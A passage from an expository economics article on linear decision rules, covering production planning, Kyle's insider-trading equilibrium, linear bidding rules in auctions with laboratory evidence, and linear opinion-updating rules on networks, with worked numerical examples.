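Mistakes in estimating the costs did not seem to matter much. Klein reports that overestimating them by 100%, or underestimating them by 50%, would have raised the factory's costs by only 11%. In the one-period example, a firm that believes changing output is twice as expensive as it really is produces 106.7 instead of 110, and its expected cost rises from 1,800 to about 1,822. The increase is small because small errors in the action have very little effect on cost near the minimum of a quadratic function. *Sensitivity Analysis of Cost Coefficient Estimates* later calculated how far a 1% error in any one of the paint factory's cost coefficients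 would change the first month's decisions, and how much this would cost.

The rule became famous among management researchers, but companies didn't adopt it. According to INFORMS's history *20th Century Management Science at PPG*, even the paint company did not lay off workers when the model prescribed it. Gelders lists other obstacles. Firms found it hard to estimate the costs, particularly in quadratic form. The model also treated all workers as alike, combined all products into one total, and assumed that the factory could start and finish every job within the month. Linear programming did not need quadratic costs and could include limits on overtime or hiring.

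More than 20 years after the linear decision rule was published, Schwarz and Johnson (1978), in *An Appraisal of the Empirical Performance of the Linear Decision Rule*, found no company that reported using it. They suspected that planning production, employment and stocks together was hardly better than just managing stocks well. Returning to the original cost comparisons, they found that the factory could have made almost all of the reported savings by changing only the size of its buffer stock, the reserve it kept in case of unexpected demand, while its managers responded to sales as usual.

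Schwarz and Johnson did not conclude that the rule was useless. In other settings it might save much more than better stock management would, but the published results did not show this. Their finding also does not contradict Simon's theorem, since a rule can be the best of all possible rules for a given cost function and still be only slightly better than a much simpler one.

### Linear rules as best replies

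Suppose everyone else in a game follows linear rules and all the underlying variables are jointly normal. The others' actions are then sums of normal variables, so they are jointly normal with whatever the agent observes. If the agent's payoff is also quadratic, the best reply among all possible rules is linear.

In these normal-quadratic games, if agents restricted to linear rules are in equilibrium, none of them would gain by switching to a nonlinear rule. So the modeller can find an equilibrium among linear rules, usually by solving for a few weights, and it will also be an equilibrium among full maximisers.

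The best-known example is a model of insider trading that Albert Kyle published in 1985. An insider knows the value v of an asset, which is normally distributed with mean p₀ and standard deviation σᵥ. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to v, and their total order is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σᵤ. Market makers see only the sum y of the insider's order and the noise traders' order. Competition forces them to set the price equal to the expected value of the asset given y.

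Suppose the market makers follow a linear rule and set the price at p₀ + λy. An insider who orders x shares then expects a profit of x(v − p₀ − λx), which is highest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). The insider's best order is therefore β(v − p₀), where β = 1/(2λ). If the insider follows this rule, v and y are jointly normal, so the expected value of v given y is linear in y. Its weight on y is the covariance of v and y divided by the variance of y, or βσᵥ²/(β²σᵥ² + σᵤ²). Setting this equal to λ gives the equilibrium:

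β = σᵤ/σᵥ and λ = σᵥ/(2σᵤ)

For example, let the asset's value have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 4, and let the noise traders' order have a standard deviation of 100 shares. Then β is 25 and λ is 0.02. If the asset is worth 54, the insider buys 100 shares, the expected price rises to 52, and the insider's expected profit is 200. Ordering 50 or 150 shares would reduce the expected profit to 150. If the noise traders' order had a standard deviation of 200, the insider would buy 200 shares and the expected price would still be 52, because the extra noise hides the larger order. The insider would earn twice as much, at the noise traders' expense. In both cases the price reveals half of what the insider knows, in the sense that seeing it halves the variance of the asset's value.

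The insider's best reply is linear because expected profit is quadratic, but the linearity of the market makers' reply also depends on normality. Suppose the asset is worth either 46 or 54, with equal probability, and the insider follows the same rule as before, selling 100 shares at the low value and buying 100 at the high one. The best linear price is still 50 + 0.02y. For a total order of y = 300 shares, this gives a price of 56, even though the asset is worth at most 54. Market makers who can use any rule would set a price of about 53.98. Their best rule is an S-shaped curve that levels off near 46 and 54, and the insider's original rule is no longer the best reply to it.

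Later models use the same approach for trading over many periods. In *Strategic Execution in the Presence of an Uninformed Arbitrageur*, Moallemi, Park and Van Roy (2008) study a trader who must sell a large holding while a rival watches the price for signs of the sale. The rival hopes to sell first and buy back later at a lower price. In equilibrium, the trader's orders are linear in both players' holdings and in the rival's estimate of how much the trader has left to sell. The rival's orders are linear in that estimate and the rival's own holding.

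These linear rules can produce quite elaborate behaviour because the weights depend on the time remaining and on the size of the trader's orders relative to random price movements. When the orders are relatively small, the trader sells equal amounts in each period, as if there were no rival. When they are large, the trader sells most of the holding in a short burst, to give the rival less time to learn from the price. Moallemi and colleagues assume that players respond only to current holdings and beliefs and never randomise, which could exclude some equilibria. But in the equilibria they find, no player would gain by breaking either assumption.

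Proving that a linear equilibrium exists can be hard even when every best reply is linear, because the weights must be consistent with one another in every period. Kwon and Choi (2025), in *Uniqueness and Existence of Linear Equilibrium with a Constrained Trader*, consider a trader who must own a certain number of shares by the final date. Only the trader knows this target, which is correlated with the asset's value, so market makers try to infer from each order how much more the trader will buy.

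The equations for the weights run backwards from the final date and must match two known quantities at the start. Kwon and Choi rescaled the problem so that only one quantity had to be matched, which let them prove that a solution exists. In a richer model from 2019, with a second strategic trader, researchers had computed an equilibrium numerically but could not prove that it existed.

Kwon and Choi also show that in every linear equilibrium of their model, the trader's orders depend only on how much the market makers expect the trader still to buy and on how far the true amount differs from that expectation. This does not rule out equilibria in which prices are nonlinear in the orders.

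Other equilibria are possible because the argument for linear replies assumes that everyone else's rule is linear. If one agent follows a non-linear rule, the variables that others observe may no longer be normal, and their best replies may be non-linear too. Suppose an adviser knows a state that is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and sends a number to a listener, who then takes an action. Both lose the squared difference between the action and the state. In one equilibrium, the adviser sends the state itself and the listener chooses an action equal to the number received. Both rules are linear, and the loss is zero.

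In another equilibrium, the adviser sends 1 if the state is positive and −1 if it is negative. The listener takes the action 0.8 after any positive message and −0.8 after any other, since positive states average about 0.8. The adviser can't do better by sending more precise numbers, because the listener would respond only to the sign. The listener can't do better either, because the messages contain no further information. The average loss is about 0.36. The linear equilibrium is better here, but Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1968 that non-linear rules can beat every linear one even when two agents share a quadratic cost and all the variables are normally distributed.

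## What does the restriction show about bidding in auctions?

Economists have used linear rules to study auctions since the 1960s. The best bid depends on the number of rivals, what they know and how they bid, so the full problem is often too hard to solve.

In a first-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Bidding the full value of the object leaves no profit, so bidders shade, meaning they bid less than the object is worth to them. More shading makes winning more profitable but less likely. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders who know their own value have no reason to shade, because their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. Suppose a bidder with a value of 100 bids 90. If the best rival bid is below 90, the bidder wins and pays the same as with a bid of 100. If it is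 between 90 and 100, the bidder loses an auction that a bid of 100 would have won at a profit.

Bidders who can only estimate an object's value also face the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has often overestimated the value. Suppose four companies estimate the value of the same oil field, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of $10 million. The highest estimate will be about $10.3 million too high on average. Companies that shade their bids by less than this will tend to lose money when they win.

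### Bidding a fixed multiple of an estimate

The operations researcher Michael Rothkopf studied bidders who follow multiplicative rules, such as always bidding 60% of their estimate, and who choose the multiple before they see the estimate. In 1969 he showed that if bidders have no prior information about the value, there is an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same multiple and nobody would gain by switching to any other rule. Winkler and Brooks later proved a similar result for bidders who add or subtract a constant to or from their estimate.

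But bidders usually have some prior information, and then bidding a fixed multiple of the estimate is rarely ideal. Rothkopf (1980), in *On Multiplicative Bidding Strategies*, proved that the ratio of a value to its estimate cannot be statistically independent of both, unless the ratio is always the same. So if the percentage error is unrelated to the true value, it must be related to the estimate. Suppose a lease is worth 100 or 200, and the estimate is always half or double the true value. An estimate of 400 must be too high and an estimate of 50 must be too low, but a multiplicative rule bids the same multiple of both.

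Rothkopf (1980), in *Equilibrium Linear Bidding Strategies*, let bidders add a constant as well, and found formulas for the equilibrium rules when the estimates follow a Weibull distribution, a flexible distribution for positive quantities. These rules become nearly multiplicative when the estimates are much more accurate than the prior information.

Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Weber (1979), in *On the Non-Existence of Multiplicative Equilibrium Bidding Strategies*, asked whether multiplicative rules remain in equilibrium once bidders may use any rule. In their model, each bidder has a private estimate and all bidders see one public estimate, which has the same effect as prior information. They work with logarithms, which turn multiples into sums. Their proof uses two bidders, and each estimate equals the true value plus an independent normal error with variance 1.

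A bidder with private estimate x and public estimate w should expect the rival's private estimate to be around (x + w)/2, with a variance of 1.5. If x equals w, the probability that the rival's estimate is lower than x is 50%. It is 79% if x is 2 above w, and 21% if x is 2 below w. Without the public estimate, it would be 50% for any x. Prior information therefore lets bidders judge whether they are likely to have the higher estimate, and their best bid depends on this.

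Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Weber then argue by contradiction. If an equilibrium rule had a closed-form formula, meaning one built from a finite number of standard operations, the condition for the best bid would also give a closed-form formula for this probability. But it is a cumulative normal probability, which has no such formula. So no closed-form rule can be a symmetric equilibrium. This excludes all multiplicative rules, as well as multiples of the best combined estimate of the value. That estimate summarises what a bidder knows about the lease, but not what they know about the rivals' estimates.

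The proof does not establish how far multiplicative rules are from equilibrium. Engelbrecht-Wiggans (1979), in *Bidding in Auctions with Multiplicative Lognormal Errors*, measured the gap in an eight-company example based on a US sale of offshore oil leases. When all eight companies use the equilibrium multiple, each expects a profit of about $2.8 million per lease. If one company could use any rule while the others kept using the multiple, it would expect about $4.1 million, over 40% more.

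The gap is large because prior information matters a great deal in this example. If one company's estimate is ten times as high as another's, the lease is worth only about 6.3 times as much on average, because very high estimates tend to include large errors, but a multiplicative rule still makes the bid ten times as high. A lone company could get almost all of the extra profit by correcting its estimate for the prior information and then bidding a multiple of the result. But if all eight companies did this, each would expect only about $2.3 million, and a single company that could use any rule would expect $2.8 million.

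Engelbrecht-Wiggans also supposed that after each auction, every company switched to the rule that would have been best against its rivals' latest rules. When the companies started with multiplicative rules, their profits came within a few percent of the equilibrium level after two or three rounds. Each company earned about $2.3 million in equilibrium, less than the $2.8 million it earned when they all used the same multiple.

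### Subtracting a constant from the value

*Simple Auctions* (Compte and Postlewaite, 2013) studies a different linear rule, bidding one's value minus a constant. It describes someone who values a painting at $1,100 but has no idea how this compares with other people's values. If the person valued it at $1,200 instead, that might be because of something everyone else likes about the painting too. Compte and Postlewaite therefore assume that bidders do not use their own value to judge how it ranks among the others.

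In their model, each bidder's value is v = α + x, where α is the same for everyone and x is drawn separately for each bidder from the same distribution. Each bidder sees v but not α or x, and bids v − g, choosing only g.

Suppose there are n bidders and all the rivals subtract g, while one bidder subtracts g′. The common part raises all bids equally, so it does not affect who wins. The bidder wins if their personal part exceeds the highest rival's by more than g′ − g. Let P(y) be the probability that it does so by more than y. Since the bidder gains g′ on winning, the average payoff is

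g′ × P(g′ − g).

In a symmetric equilibrium, g′ = g must be the best choice. If the bidder increases g′ slightly, the profit from winning rises, which is worth P(0) per unit. By symmetry, P(0) = 1/n. But the probability of winning also falls at some rate D, and each lost win costs g. The two effects balance when 1/n = gD, so

g = 1/(nD).

The rate D is the expected density of the personal part at the highest rival's draw. Extra shading changes who wins only when the bidder is almost level with that rival, and the density measures how often this happens. If personal parts are tightly bunched, D is large, so bidders shade only a little.

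If four bidders have personal parts uniformly distributed over a range of width 1, the density is 1 throughout, so D = 1 and each bidder subtracts g = 0.25. Each wins a quarter of the time and has an average payoff of 0.0625. A bidder who subtracted 0.35 instead would win 16% of the time and average 0.057. One who subtracted 0.15 would win 35% of the time but average 0.052.

Values and revenues here are measured from the bottom of the personal range. The highest of the four personal parts averages 0.8, so a first-price auction raises 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55 on average. In a second-price auction, the best constant is zero, and the winner pays the second-highest value, which averages 0.60.

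The result is different in the standard independent-values model, where each bidder also knows the common part and can use any rule. If the rivals bid 0.75 times their personal part, a bid of b wins with probability (b/0.75)³. The average payoff is then proportional to (x − b)b³, which is highest at b = 0.75x. The first-price auction therefore raises 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60, the same as the second-price auction, which is an example of the revenue equivalence theorem.

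| | Constant shading | Independent values |
|---|---|---|
| First-price bid | x − 0.25 | 0.75x |
| Bid when x = 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Bid when x = 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| First-price revenue | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Second-price revenue | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The difference comes from bidders with low values. In the independent-values model, they know someone else probably has a higher value, so they shade very little, which forces their rivals to bid more. With constant shading, they shade as much as anyone else.

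### Results that are easier to obtain

Because there is only one number to find for each bidder, the problem resembles price-setting among firms that sell similar products, and the effects of changing the environment are easy to calculate. In the uniform case, doubling the width of the personal range doubles g, and doubling the number of bidders halves it. If bidders are risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of profit, g also halves.

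The restriction also makes it easier to see why there may be no equilibrium in which each bidder always subtracts the same amount. Compte and Postlewaite (2010), in *Notes on auctions*, give an example with two bidders whose personal parts usually differ by less than 0.08 but sometimes by as much as 1. Because close contests are so common, the formula gives a g of only 0.125, and an average payoff of 0.0625. But a bidder can earn slightly more, about 0.0633, by subtracting 0.56 and hoping to be far ahead, so no single constant is an equilibrium. There is an equilibrium in which each bidder randomizes, subtracting 0.47 about 3% of the time and 0.13 otherwise. A constant-shading rule also guarantees that higher values lead to higher bids, which economists have to check in standard models.

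First-price auctions can raise more than second-price ones in this model. Suppose the four bidders' personal range is equally likely to have a width of 1 or 3, but they don't know which. In equilibrium they subtract g = 0.375, which is the winner's gain in a first-price auction. In a second-price auction the winner gains the gap between the two highest values, which averages 0.40, so the seller does slightly better with the first-price auction. When the range is wide, the leading bidder could safely shade more but doesn't know it. Compte and Postlewaite show that a seller who knows the width should keep it secret. If the bidders learned it, they would subtract 0.25 or 0.75, and the winner's average gain would rise from 0.375 to 0.50.

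The model can also include errors in judging the value. Equilibrium shading then has two parts. The first is 1/(nD) as before, where D now depends on how widely the estimates are spread. The second corrects for the winner's curse and equals the average error of a bidder who ties for the highest estimate.

In the oil field example, the value is the same for all four companies, so their estimates differ only because of errors. The first part is $9.7 million and the second is $5.4 million, so each company bids $15.1 million below its estimate. Since the winner's estimate is $10.3 million too high on average, the winner makes an average profit of $4.8 million. Each company would bid $17.7 million below its estimate if there were two companies, and $17.6 million below if there were ten. Adding a few rivals makes companies bid more aggressively, but with many rivals the winner's curse becomes the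 stronger influence and they bid more cautiously. Engelbrecht-Wiggans found the same pattern for multiplicative rules.

Doubling the errors in this example would also double the winner's average profit. In standard models, worse information often reduces that profit, because full maximisers' estimates become more alike, as in the coin-jar example, and this increases competition. Compte and Postlewaite again regard this result as an artefact of assuming that everyone knows the distribution. Even in their own model, though, a small amount of noise in a first-price auction can benefit the seller if the personal parts already vary enough, because the winner's excess optimism then outweighs the weaker competition.

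### Shading that cannot vary with value

This simplicity prevents bidders from responding to being unusually far ahead or behind. In the four-bidder example, a bidder whose personal part is 0.2 bids 0.05 below the bottom of the range and almost never wins. A bidder who knew the common part would bid more in that position.

Such mistakes reduce payoffs only slightly here, because a bidder with a low value has little chance of winning. If the three rivals continued to subtract 0.25, a bidder who knew the common part and could use any rule would bid 0.75x − 0.0625 and raise the average payoff from 0.0625 to about 0.064. This 3% gain is far smaller than the gain of over 40% in the oil lease example. The painting bidders know their own values, so they only misjudge their rank, whereas oil companies with high estimates also overpay because of their errors.

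Compte and Postlewaite suggest enlarging the class of rules gradually, for instance by letting bidders subtract different amounts after good and bad news about their rank. A bidder might get such news from seeing a rival in an expensive suit. Suppose there are two bidders, with personal parts uniformly distributed over a range of width 1, and each learns whether their value is the higher one. The bidder with the lower value then subtracts about 0.21, and the other responds by subtracting 0.40. Both bid more aggressively in this case than they would without the information, when each would subtract 0.50.

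### The same rule from an assumption about information

Constant shading can also arise without any restriction on the rules if the prior is diffuse, meaning that the common part is equally likely to be any number in a very wide range.

Let f be the density of the personal part and h the density of the common part. For a bidder with value v, the density of the personal part is

f(x)h(v − x) / ∫f(y)h(v − y)dy.

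If h is constant over the relevant range, it cancels and the expression reduces to f(x), so learning v gives the bidder no information about x. If the rivals all subtract g, the bidder faces the same trade-off between profit and the probability of winning at every value, so subtracting the same constant is always best. An equilibrium in constant shading is therefore still an equilibrium when bidders can use any rule.

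The exceptions are values near the ends of the range. If the common part is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1,000 and the personal part between 0 and 1, only values below 1 or above 1,000 are informative, and these occur about 0.1% of the time. The same reasoning, applied to percentages instead of amounts, explains Rothkopf's 1969 result.

In *Computing Profit-Maximizing Bid Shading Factors in First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, Fagandini and Dierickx (2022) checked the equivalence for bidders who estimate a common value with normal errors. When the prior was diffuse, the constants they computed exactly matched the known equilibrium among all rules. They then applied the method to auctions too complicated to solve directly, such as those where some rivals ignore the winner's curse. Sophisticated bidders who overlook such rivals usually bid too much, but they bid too little if their only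 rival ignores the winner's curse.

Fagandini and Dierickx acknowledge that it may seem unrealistic to subtract 2 from both an estimate of 5 and an estimate of 100. They point out that if the rule is applied to logarithms, bidders subtract a constant percentage instead of a constant amount.

So an economist who restricts bidders to constant shading may be describing people with limited ability, or full maximisers who cannot tell whether their value is high. Compte and Postlewaite prefer the first interpretation, partly because other settings, such as decisions over time, may have no equivalent of a diffuse prior. The two interpretations predict the same bids until the bidders' information changes. If the four bidders in the uniform example learned the common part, full maximisers would bid 0.75x, and revenue in the first-price auction would rise from 0.55 to 0.60. Bidders who could only subtract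 a constant would still subtract 0.25.

### Constant shading in the laboratory

Laboratory auctions usually provide this kind of information because values or costs come from the same range in every round. Participants can therefore learn whether a value is high or low and adjust their shading accordingly.

Shachat and Wei (2012), in *Procuring Commodities*, studied auctions in which sellers compete for a buyer's order and the lowest price wins. Shading here means asking for more than one's cost. Shachat (2010), in a working paper also called *Procuring Commodities*, reports that 72 students at universities in San Diego and Singapore took part in first-price auctions with three sellers each. Each student played 30 paid rounds, with new opponents and a new cost between 0 and 20 every round, for a total of 720 auctions.

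Reversing the usual roles made it easier to identify the students' rules. In an ordinary auction where values start at zero, the equilibrium bid is a fixed percentage of value, so a strategic bidder looks the same as someone following a simple percentage rule. With the roles reversed and three sellers whose costs lie between 0 and 20, the equilibrium price is 6.67 plus two-thirds of cost, so the markup falls from 6.67 at a cost of 0 to zero at a cost of 20.

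Shachat fitted a statistical model in which students could switch between three rules from one round to the next. One rule added a constant to cost, and another added a percentage. The third, a strategic rule, was the best response to the mixture of rules in use, allowing for risk aversion.

| Rule | Estimated price | Price when cost is 5 | Share of students at the start | Share after 30 rounds |
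|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant markup | Cost + 0.80 | 5.80 | 11% | 29% |
| Percentage markup | 1.30 × cost | 6.50 | 13% | 9% |
| Strategic | 4.43 + 0.79 × cost | 8.38 | 76% | 64% |

Constant markups became more common with experience, but most students still varied their markup with their cost. All three rules are linear, so the estimates do not show whether a curved rule would have fitted better.

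The theory also overpredicts the size of the constant markup. If all three sellers had added a constant, the equilibrium markup would have been 20/3, or about 6.67, and 3.33 with the square-root utility mentioned earlier. The students who added a constant added 0.80. Against rivals who followed the estimated rules, a constant of about 5 would have earned roughly three times as much as 0.80 did. These students used the kind of rule that Compte and Postlewaite assume, but did not find the best constant.

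For *Discrete Rule Learning and the Bidding of the Sexes*, Shachat and Wei (2013) ran a longer experiment with 180 students in Xiamen, China. Each took part in 100 auctions, half as a buyer and half as a seller, with either three or six bidders. The use of constant markups rose to between 35% and 40%. A later version of the study, *Discrete Rule Learning in First Price Auctions* (Shachat and Wei, 2023), also reports that constant markups were more common with six bidders than with three. Kirchkamp and Reiss had earlier estimated that about 30% of bidders in a similar experiment subtracted a fixed amount.

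The constants were again small. Buyers with values between 20 and 40 bid only about 0.60 below their value, although the equilibrium constant would be 6.67 with three bidders and 3.33 with six. Male buyers earned an average of 0.13 yuan per auction when they subtracted a constant and 0.76 yuan when they bid strategically.

The students responded to results, but their responses did not lead them to the best constant markup. After winning with a constant markup, they often switched to the strategic rule. The probability of keeping the constant markup was at least 80% after an ordinary loss, but between 45% and 61% after a win. Students who bid strategically and lost an auction they could have won at a profit were more likely to switch to a simple rule, and this effect was stronger among women. Shachat and Wei suggest that such losses made the students doubt their ability to bid strategically,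 so they turned to a rule that was easier to follow and whose rewards were easier to judge.

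## What does the restriction show about how opinions spread?

In the auction models, each bidder acts once. Opinions are harder to model because they circulate, so a friend's opinion may partly repeat what the listener told the friend last week. Economists represent this with a network in which a link means that one person listens to another. Everyone starts with a signal equal to the true state plus an independent error. People then exchange opinions for many rounds without receiving new evidence.

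### Why Bayesian updating is hard on a network

A Bayesian revises beliefs according to the laws of probability. This gives the best possible rule under squared loss, but on a network the agent must know where each opinion came from.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol have equally accurate signals. Ann and Carol each talk to Bob, but not to each other. After one round, Bob's opinion is the average of all three signals, and Carol's is the average of Bob's and her own. Carol should now copy Bob. If she averages his new opinion with hers, she counts Bob's signal and her own twice, and gives Ann's a weight of one-sixth instead of one-third.

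Carol can avoid this mistake if she knows who listens to whom, but doing so quickly gets harder as the network grows. Banerjee and Compte (2020), in *Information Aggregation under (not so) Naive Learning*, point out that a Bayesian has to consider every route by which a signal could have arrived. If ten people all talk to each other, there are 109,601 routes that visit nobody twice between any two of them. With 20 people, there are about 17 quadrillion.

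Allowing for other people's mistakes makes Bayesian guesses even harder to compute. In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) considered seven people who exchange yes-or-no guesses for six rounds. If a computer needed one second to find the Bayesian guesses when nobody makes mistakes, it would need about 377 million years when people sometimes do.

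### Repeated averaging

The usual alternative is the DeGroot rule, which the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974. Each person's new opinion is a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' latest opinions, and the weights stay the same in every round.

DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, interpret this rule as a natural mistake. Averaging is correct in the first round if the errors are independent and normal and people know how accurate each signal is. The mistake is to keep using the same weights afterwards, as if later opinions contained only fresh information. DeMarzo and colleagues call this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias". It makes well-connected people influential even if their signals are no more accurate than anyone else's.

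Persuasion bias also tends to line up opinions on different issues along a single left-right spectrum. For example, four people might form two pairs. In each round, everyone gives 45% weight to their own opinion, 45% to their partner's and 10% to the opinion of one person in the other pair. Differences within the pairs then shrink by 90% per round, but the difference between the pairs' averages shrinks by only 20%. After five rounds, partners agree almost perfectly, while a third of the difference between the pairs remains. The same happens on every issue they discuss, so until all four eventually agree on everything, someone who knows how they divide on taxes can predict how they divide on immigration.

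In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2007) asked when such a consensus is accurate. A person's influence is the weight of their signal in the final consensus. It equals the sum of their listeners' influences, each multiplied by the weight that listener gives the person. They proved that the consensus approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the largest influence shrinks to zero.

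Suppose 101 people with signal errors of variance 1 each give equal weight to their own opinion and to every neighbour's. If they form a circle and each listens to the two people beside them, everyone has the same influence, and the consensus has an error variance of 1/101, or about 0.01. No rule could do better on average. If they instead form a star, in which everyone exchanges opinions only with one person at the centre, that person has about a third of the total influence. The error variance is then about 0.12, and adding more people never brings it below 0.11.

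However, the circle's most persistent disagreements take about 540 rounds to halve, compared with one round in the star. Golub and Jackson note that there is no general connection between how quickly a group agrees and whether it is right.

DeMarzo and colleagues found that repeated averaging uses information perfectly in a group of fixed size only if the weights satisfy a very special condition. Golub and Jackson's result is more encouraging because they only require the consensus to be accurate in large groups. But it depends on people talking repeatedly. In *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017), people act one after another and treat their predecessors' actions as independent evidence. The first people to act then have too much influence, and the group may settle on a wrong answer or never agree.

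### Holding on to a first opinion

The DeGroot rule leads to consensus in any connected network, but real groups often settle into lasting disagreement. In 1990 the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen proposed a rule that allows for this, by letting people keep some weight on their first opinion:

new opinion = (1 − k) × current opinion + k × [m × first opinion + (1 − m) × what the person hears]

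The person hears a weighted average of the neighbours' latest opinions, possibly with an error. k is how fast the person adjusts, and m is the weight on the person's first opinion. If m is 0, this is the DeGroot rule.

Most models fix m and k in advance. Banerjee and Compte (2024), in *Consensus and Disagreement*, let people choose them, following the approach of Compte and Postlewaite. Each person picks one m and one k to use across many problems, aiming to bring their long-run opinion as close to the truth as possible on average. The outcome is an equilibrium within the class of allowed rules.

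If people hear each other perfectly, they all choose the DeGroot rule. Suppose two people have equally accurate signals. Each would like to give both signals equal weight, but each person's opinion already contains some of the other's signal. Each person's best m is therefore always slightly below the other's m, and the two choices are consistent only when both are zero, which is the DeGroot rule.

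The speeds of adjustment then determine who has more influence. If one signal has an error variance of 1 and the other 4, the best estimate weights them 80% and 20%. The two people reach this consensus if the better-informed person adjusts a quarter as fast as the other. Banerjee and Compte prove that in any connected network, the equilibrium without errors uses everyone's signals optimally.

### Why small errors matter so much

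Banerjee and Compte then assume that people mishear each other. Each person's error is persistent, meaning it is the same in every round. For example, someone might always think others are a little more optimistic than they really are.

Under the DeGroot rule, even a tiny error of this kind eventually pushes opinions arbitrarily far from the truth. Suppose two people start with opinions of 10 and 12, and each moves halfway towards what they hear. The first person always hears the second person's opinion as 0.1 higher than it is. After one round, their opinions are 11.05 and 11. From then on, both rise by 0.025 per round, because the first person keeps moving towards the misheard opinion and the second person follows. After 100 rounds, both opinions are about 13.5 and still rising. If both people instead put a weight of 0.2 on their first opinions and 0.8 on what they hear, the opinions settle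 at about 11.11 and 11.29.

As long as one person puts a weight m above 0 on their own signal, everyone's opinions settle down. But anyone whose m is 0 then has no influence, because their signal gradually disappears. Banerjee and Compte show that any m below v/(1 + v), where v is the variance of the errors, is worse than that value whatever the others do. This rules out the DeGroot rule, but little else when errors are small. With v = 0.001, the limit is about 0.001, far below the equilibrium weight.

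### How much weight two people choose

In the two-person case, call the signals x₁ and x₂, and let their errors have variance 1. The persistent hearing errors are e₁ and e₂, which are independent and have variance v. Once opinions have settled, they satisfy

y₁ = m₁x₁ + (1 − m₁)(y₂ + e₁)

y₂ = m₂x₂ + (1 − m₂)(y₁ + e₂).

Substituting y₂ into the equation for y₁ gives

y₁ = p·x₁ + (1 − p)(x₂ + E),

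where p = m₁/(m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂) and E = (e₁ + (1 − m₂)e₂)/m₂.

So the first person ends up with a weighted average of their own signal and the other's, but the other's signal arrives with an accumulated error E. The division by m₂ shows the effect of repetition. If m₂ is 0.1, E is roughly ten times the sum of the two hearing errors. Its variance is

V = v(1 + (1 − m₂)²)/m₂².

The first person can't change V but can choose p by adjusting m₁. The mean squared error of y₁ is p² + (1 − p)²(1 + V), which is lowest when p/(1 − p) = 1 + V. By the formula for p, p/(1 − p) also equals m₁/((1 − m₁)m₂).

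In a symmetric equilibrium, both people choose the same m, so the ratio is 1/(1 − m). Setting this equal to 1 + V gives V = m/(1 − m), and substituting the formula for V gives

m³ = v(1 − m)(1 + (1 − m)²).

The solution is about 0.23 when v is 0.01, and about 0.12 when v is 0.001. When v is very small, the right-hand side is close to 2v, so m is close to the cube root of 2v. For m to fall by a factor of ten, the error variance has to fall by a factor of about a thousand.

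| Error variance v | Equilibrium m | Mean squared error | Best m if both use the same | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.231 | 0.565 | 0.349 | 0.541 |
| 0.001 | 0.116 | 0.531 | 0.217 | 0.514 |
| 0.0001 | 0.056 | 0.514 | 0.130 | 0.505 |

For comparison, the mean squared error would be 0.5 if the two people heard each other perfectly, and 1 if they ignored each other.

Banerjee and Compte prove that m is also proportional to the cube root of v in larger networks when v is small. Accumulated errors have a variance of roughly v/m², and people respond by raising m by a similar amount. This makes m about as large as v/m², so m³ is about as large as v.

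People therefore disagree much more than hearing errors alone would cause. When v is 0.001, hearing errors have a standard deviation of about 0.03, but the difference between the two people's final opinions has a standard deviation of 0.09. Nearly 95% of the variance of this difference comes from the weight each person gives to their own signal.

### Too little independence

Although people disagree in equilibrium, they would do better on average if they held on to their first opinions more firmly. Someone who raises m passes on fewer accumulated errors and more independent information, but other people receive most of the benefit. In the two-person case with v = 0.001, if one person raises m from 0.116 to 0.13, that person's mean squared error rises by about 0.002 and the other's falls by about 0.005.

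As hearing errors get smaller, the best common m and the equilibrium m both shrink, but the equilibrium m shrinks faster. When v is very small, the best common m is close to the fourth root of 4v, while the equilibrium m is close to the cube root of 2v. The best common m is about 1.5 times the equilibrium m when v is 0.01, and about 2.3 times when v is 0.0001.

Accumulated errors do the most harm in star networks, because everyone hears the errors of the person at the centre. Banerjee and Compte find that stars perform worse than circles in which each person listens to one other person, and groups in which everyone talks to everyone.

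They also use stars to study polarisation between two large groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, who mostly talk among themselves. In each group, members listen to a person at the centre, who passes on the group's average opinion with an error. Suppose all errors have a variance of 0.0001. If members use an m of 0.1, the average squared difference is 0.020 between two people in the same group and 0.016 between the two groups' average opinions. If m falls to 0.05, the difference within groups falls to 0.005, but the difference between groups rises to 0.072. Members follow the centre more closely, so they agree with each other more, but the centre's errors move the whole group further from the truth.

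The two groups in this example have the same interests and equally good information, so the model shows that polarisation doesn't require people to want different things or distrust the other side. It doesn't show how much real polarisation arises this way. Banerjee and Compte cite a poll in which 41% of US Republicans and 4% of Democrats did not plan to get vaccinated against Covid-19, but they do not fit their model to this or any other data.

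### What fixed weights give up

Because the weights never change, people can't listen carefully at first and then stop when the conversation becomes repetitive. If two people could change their weights, the first could average their own signal with the other's first report and then stop listening, while the second kept moving towards the first person's opinion. When v is 0.001, this would remove almost all of the damage from hearing errors, with mean squared errors of about 0.500 and 0.501 instead of 0.531 in equilibrium.

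Banerjee and Compte explain why this scheme is hard to extend. In a large network, each person would have to know their own role. Someone who stopped listening early could also miss information from people further away. If messages sometimes go missing, a first report may or may not already include the listener's own signal.

Keeping a constant weight on one's first opinion avoids these problems. Final opinions then do not depend on who speaks when, as long as everyone hears from each neighbour often enough. Under the DeGroot rule, timing affects the consensus. If two people each move halfway towards the other's opinion, they normally meet in the middle. But if one of them updates only every third round, that person's first opinion gets 87.5% of the weight in the consensus.

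Banerjee and Compte also allow for errors that change from round to round. These errors make opinions fluctuate, and people can reduce the fluctuations by adjusting more slowly. Adjusting slowly makes sense in the model because people care only about their long-run opinions. Someone who had to decide soon would want to adjust faster.

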